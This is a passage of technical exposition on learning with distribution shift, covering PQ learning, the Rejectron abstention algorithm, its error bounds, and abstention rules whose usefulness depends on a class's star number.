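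*Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) defines a new benchmark, shift multiaccuracy, for judging a learner's error.

### Abstaining on unfamiliar inputs

Goldwasser, Kalai, Kalai and Montasser introduced PQ learning in *Beyond Perturbations* (2020). The classifier may abstain on individual inputs, which avoids the waste of rejecting a whole batch because of a few strange images. The learner receives labelled examples from P and unlabelled inputs from Q, and an adversary may choose Q freely. With probability at least 1 − δ, the classifier must answer wrongly on at most a fraction ε of inputs from Q and abstain on at most a fraction ε of inputs from P.

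The Rejectron algorithm first finds a classifier h that fits the labelled examples. It then searches H for another classifier that agrees with h on those examples but disagrees with it on many of the unlabelled inputs, and repeats the search until it finds no more. The final classifier abstains wherever h disagrees with any of the classifiers found.

In the dictator example, where the first two bits of every training string are equal, Rejectron would compare the function that copies the first bit with the one that copies the second. It would then abstain on test strings whose first two bits differ, if such strings are common enough. It would still answer on all strings whose first two bits are equal, as in the training data.

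Rejectron's guarantee, as summarised in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022), limits the error on test inputs to 2ε* and the abstention rate on training inputs to ε*, where ε* depends on the sample size. According to *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021), these rates are of order √(d/m). With d = 100 and m = 1,000,000 examples, this is 1%, ignoring constants and logarithms, compared with 0.01% for ordinary realizable learning.

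One PQ learner can also handle several test distributions. If it trains on an equal mixture of P and k others, each component makes up 1/(k + 1) of the mixture. The error on any component is therefore at most k + 1 times the error on the mixture, so a mixture error of at most ε/(k + 1) guarantees an error of at most ε on each component.

The definition limits abstention only on P. If the new scanner's images look nothing like the old ones, a PQ learner may abstain on all of them and still meet its guarantee. Rejectron also needs an exact ERM solver, which may be infeasible for networks. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) gives a different algorithm for classes whose members low-degree polynomials can approximate closely from above and below. It limits the share of test inputs that the classifier accepts and mislabels to

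λ_test + R(λ_train + training error) + ε.

λ_train and λ_test are the errors of a single reference classifier in the class on the training and test distributions, and R > 1 is a parameter. If the reference classifier makes no errors on either distribution, a training error of 0.1% with R = 20 and ε = 0.01 gives a bound of 3%.

A PQ learner can act as a TDS learner by rejecting a batch whenever it would abstain on too many of the batch's inputs. The title of the 2026 equivalence paper also claims the less obvious converse, that a learner that can only accept or reject whole batches can be turned into one that judges individual inputs. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) adapts Rejectron to a system that imitates an expert's actions and must decide when conditions have become too unfamiliar to continue.

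A stricter rule answers only if all classifiers in H that fit the examples so far agree on the new input. In the realizable setting, it never makes a mistake, and an adversary can only make it abstain. For thresholds on the real line, it abstains only on inputs between the nearest examples with different labels. After 999 random examples, a new input from the same distribution falls there with probability at most 0.2%.

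This rule can become useless for richer classes. Suppose the inputs lie on a circle, all with label 0, and H contains the linear classifiers in the plane. A line can separate any single point from all the others, so for each new point, some classifier fits the earlier examples but labels the new point 1, and the rule always abstains. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) cites the result that the rule's worst-case share of abstentions falls to zero if and only if the class has a finite star number, a measure of how many points can be singled out in this way. Linear classifiers in the plane have an infinite star number, and so does any network class that contains them.
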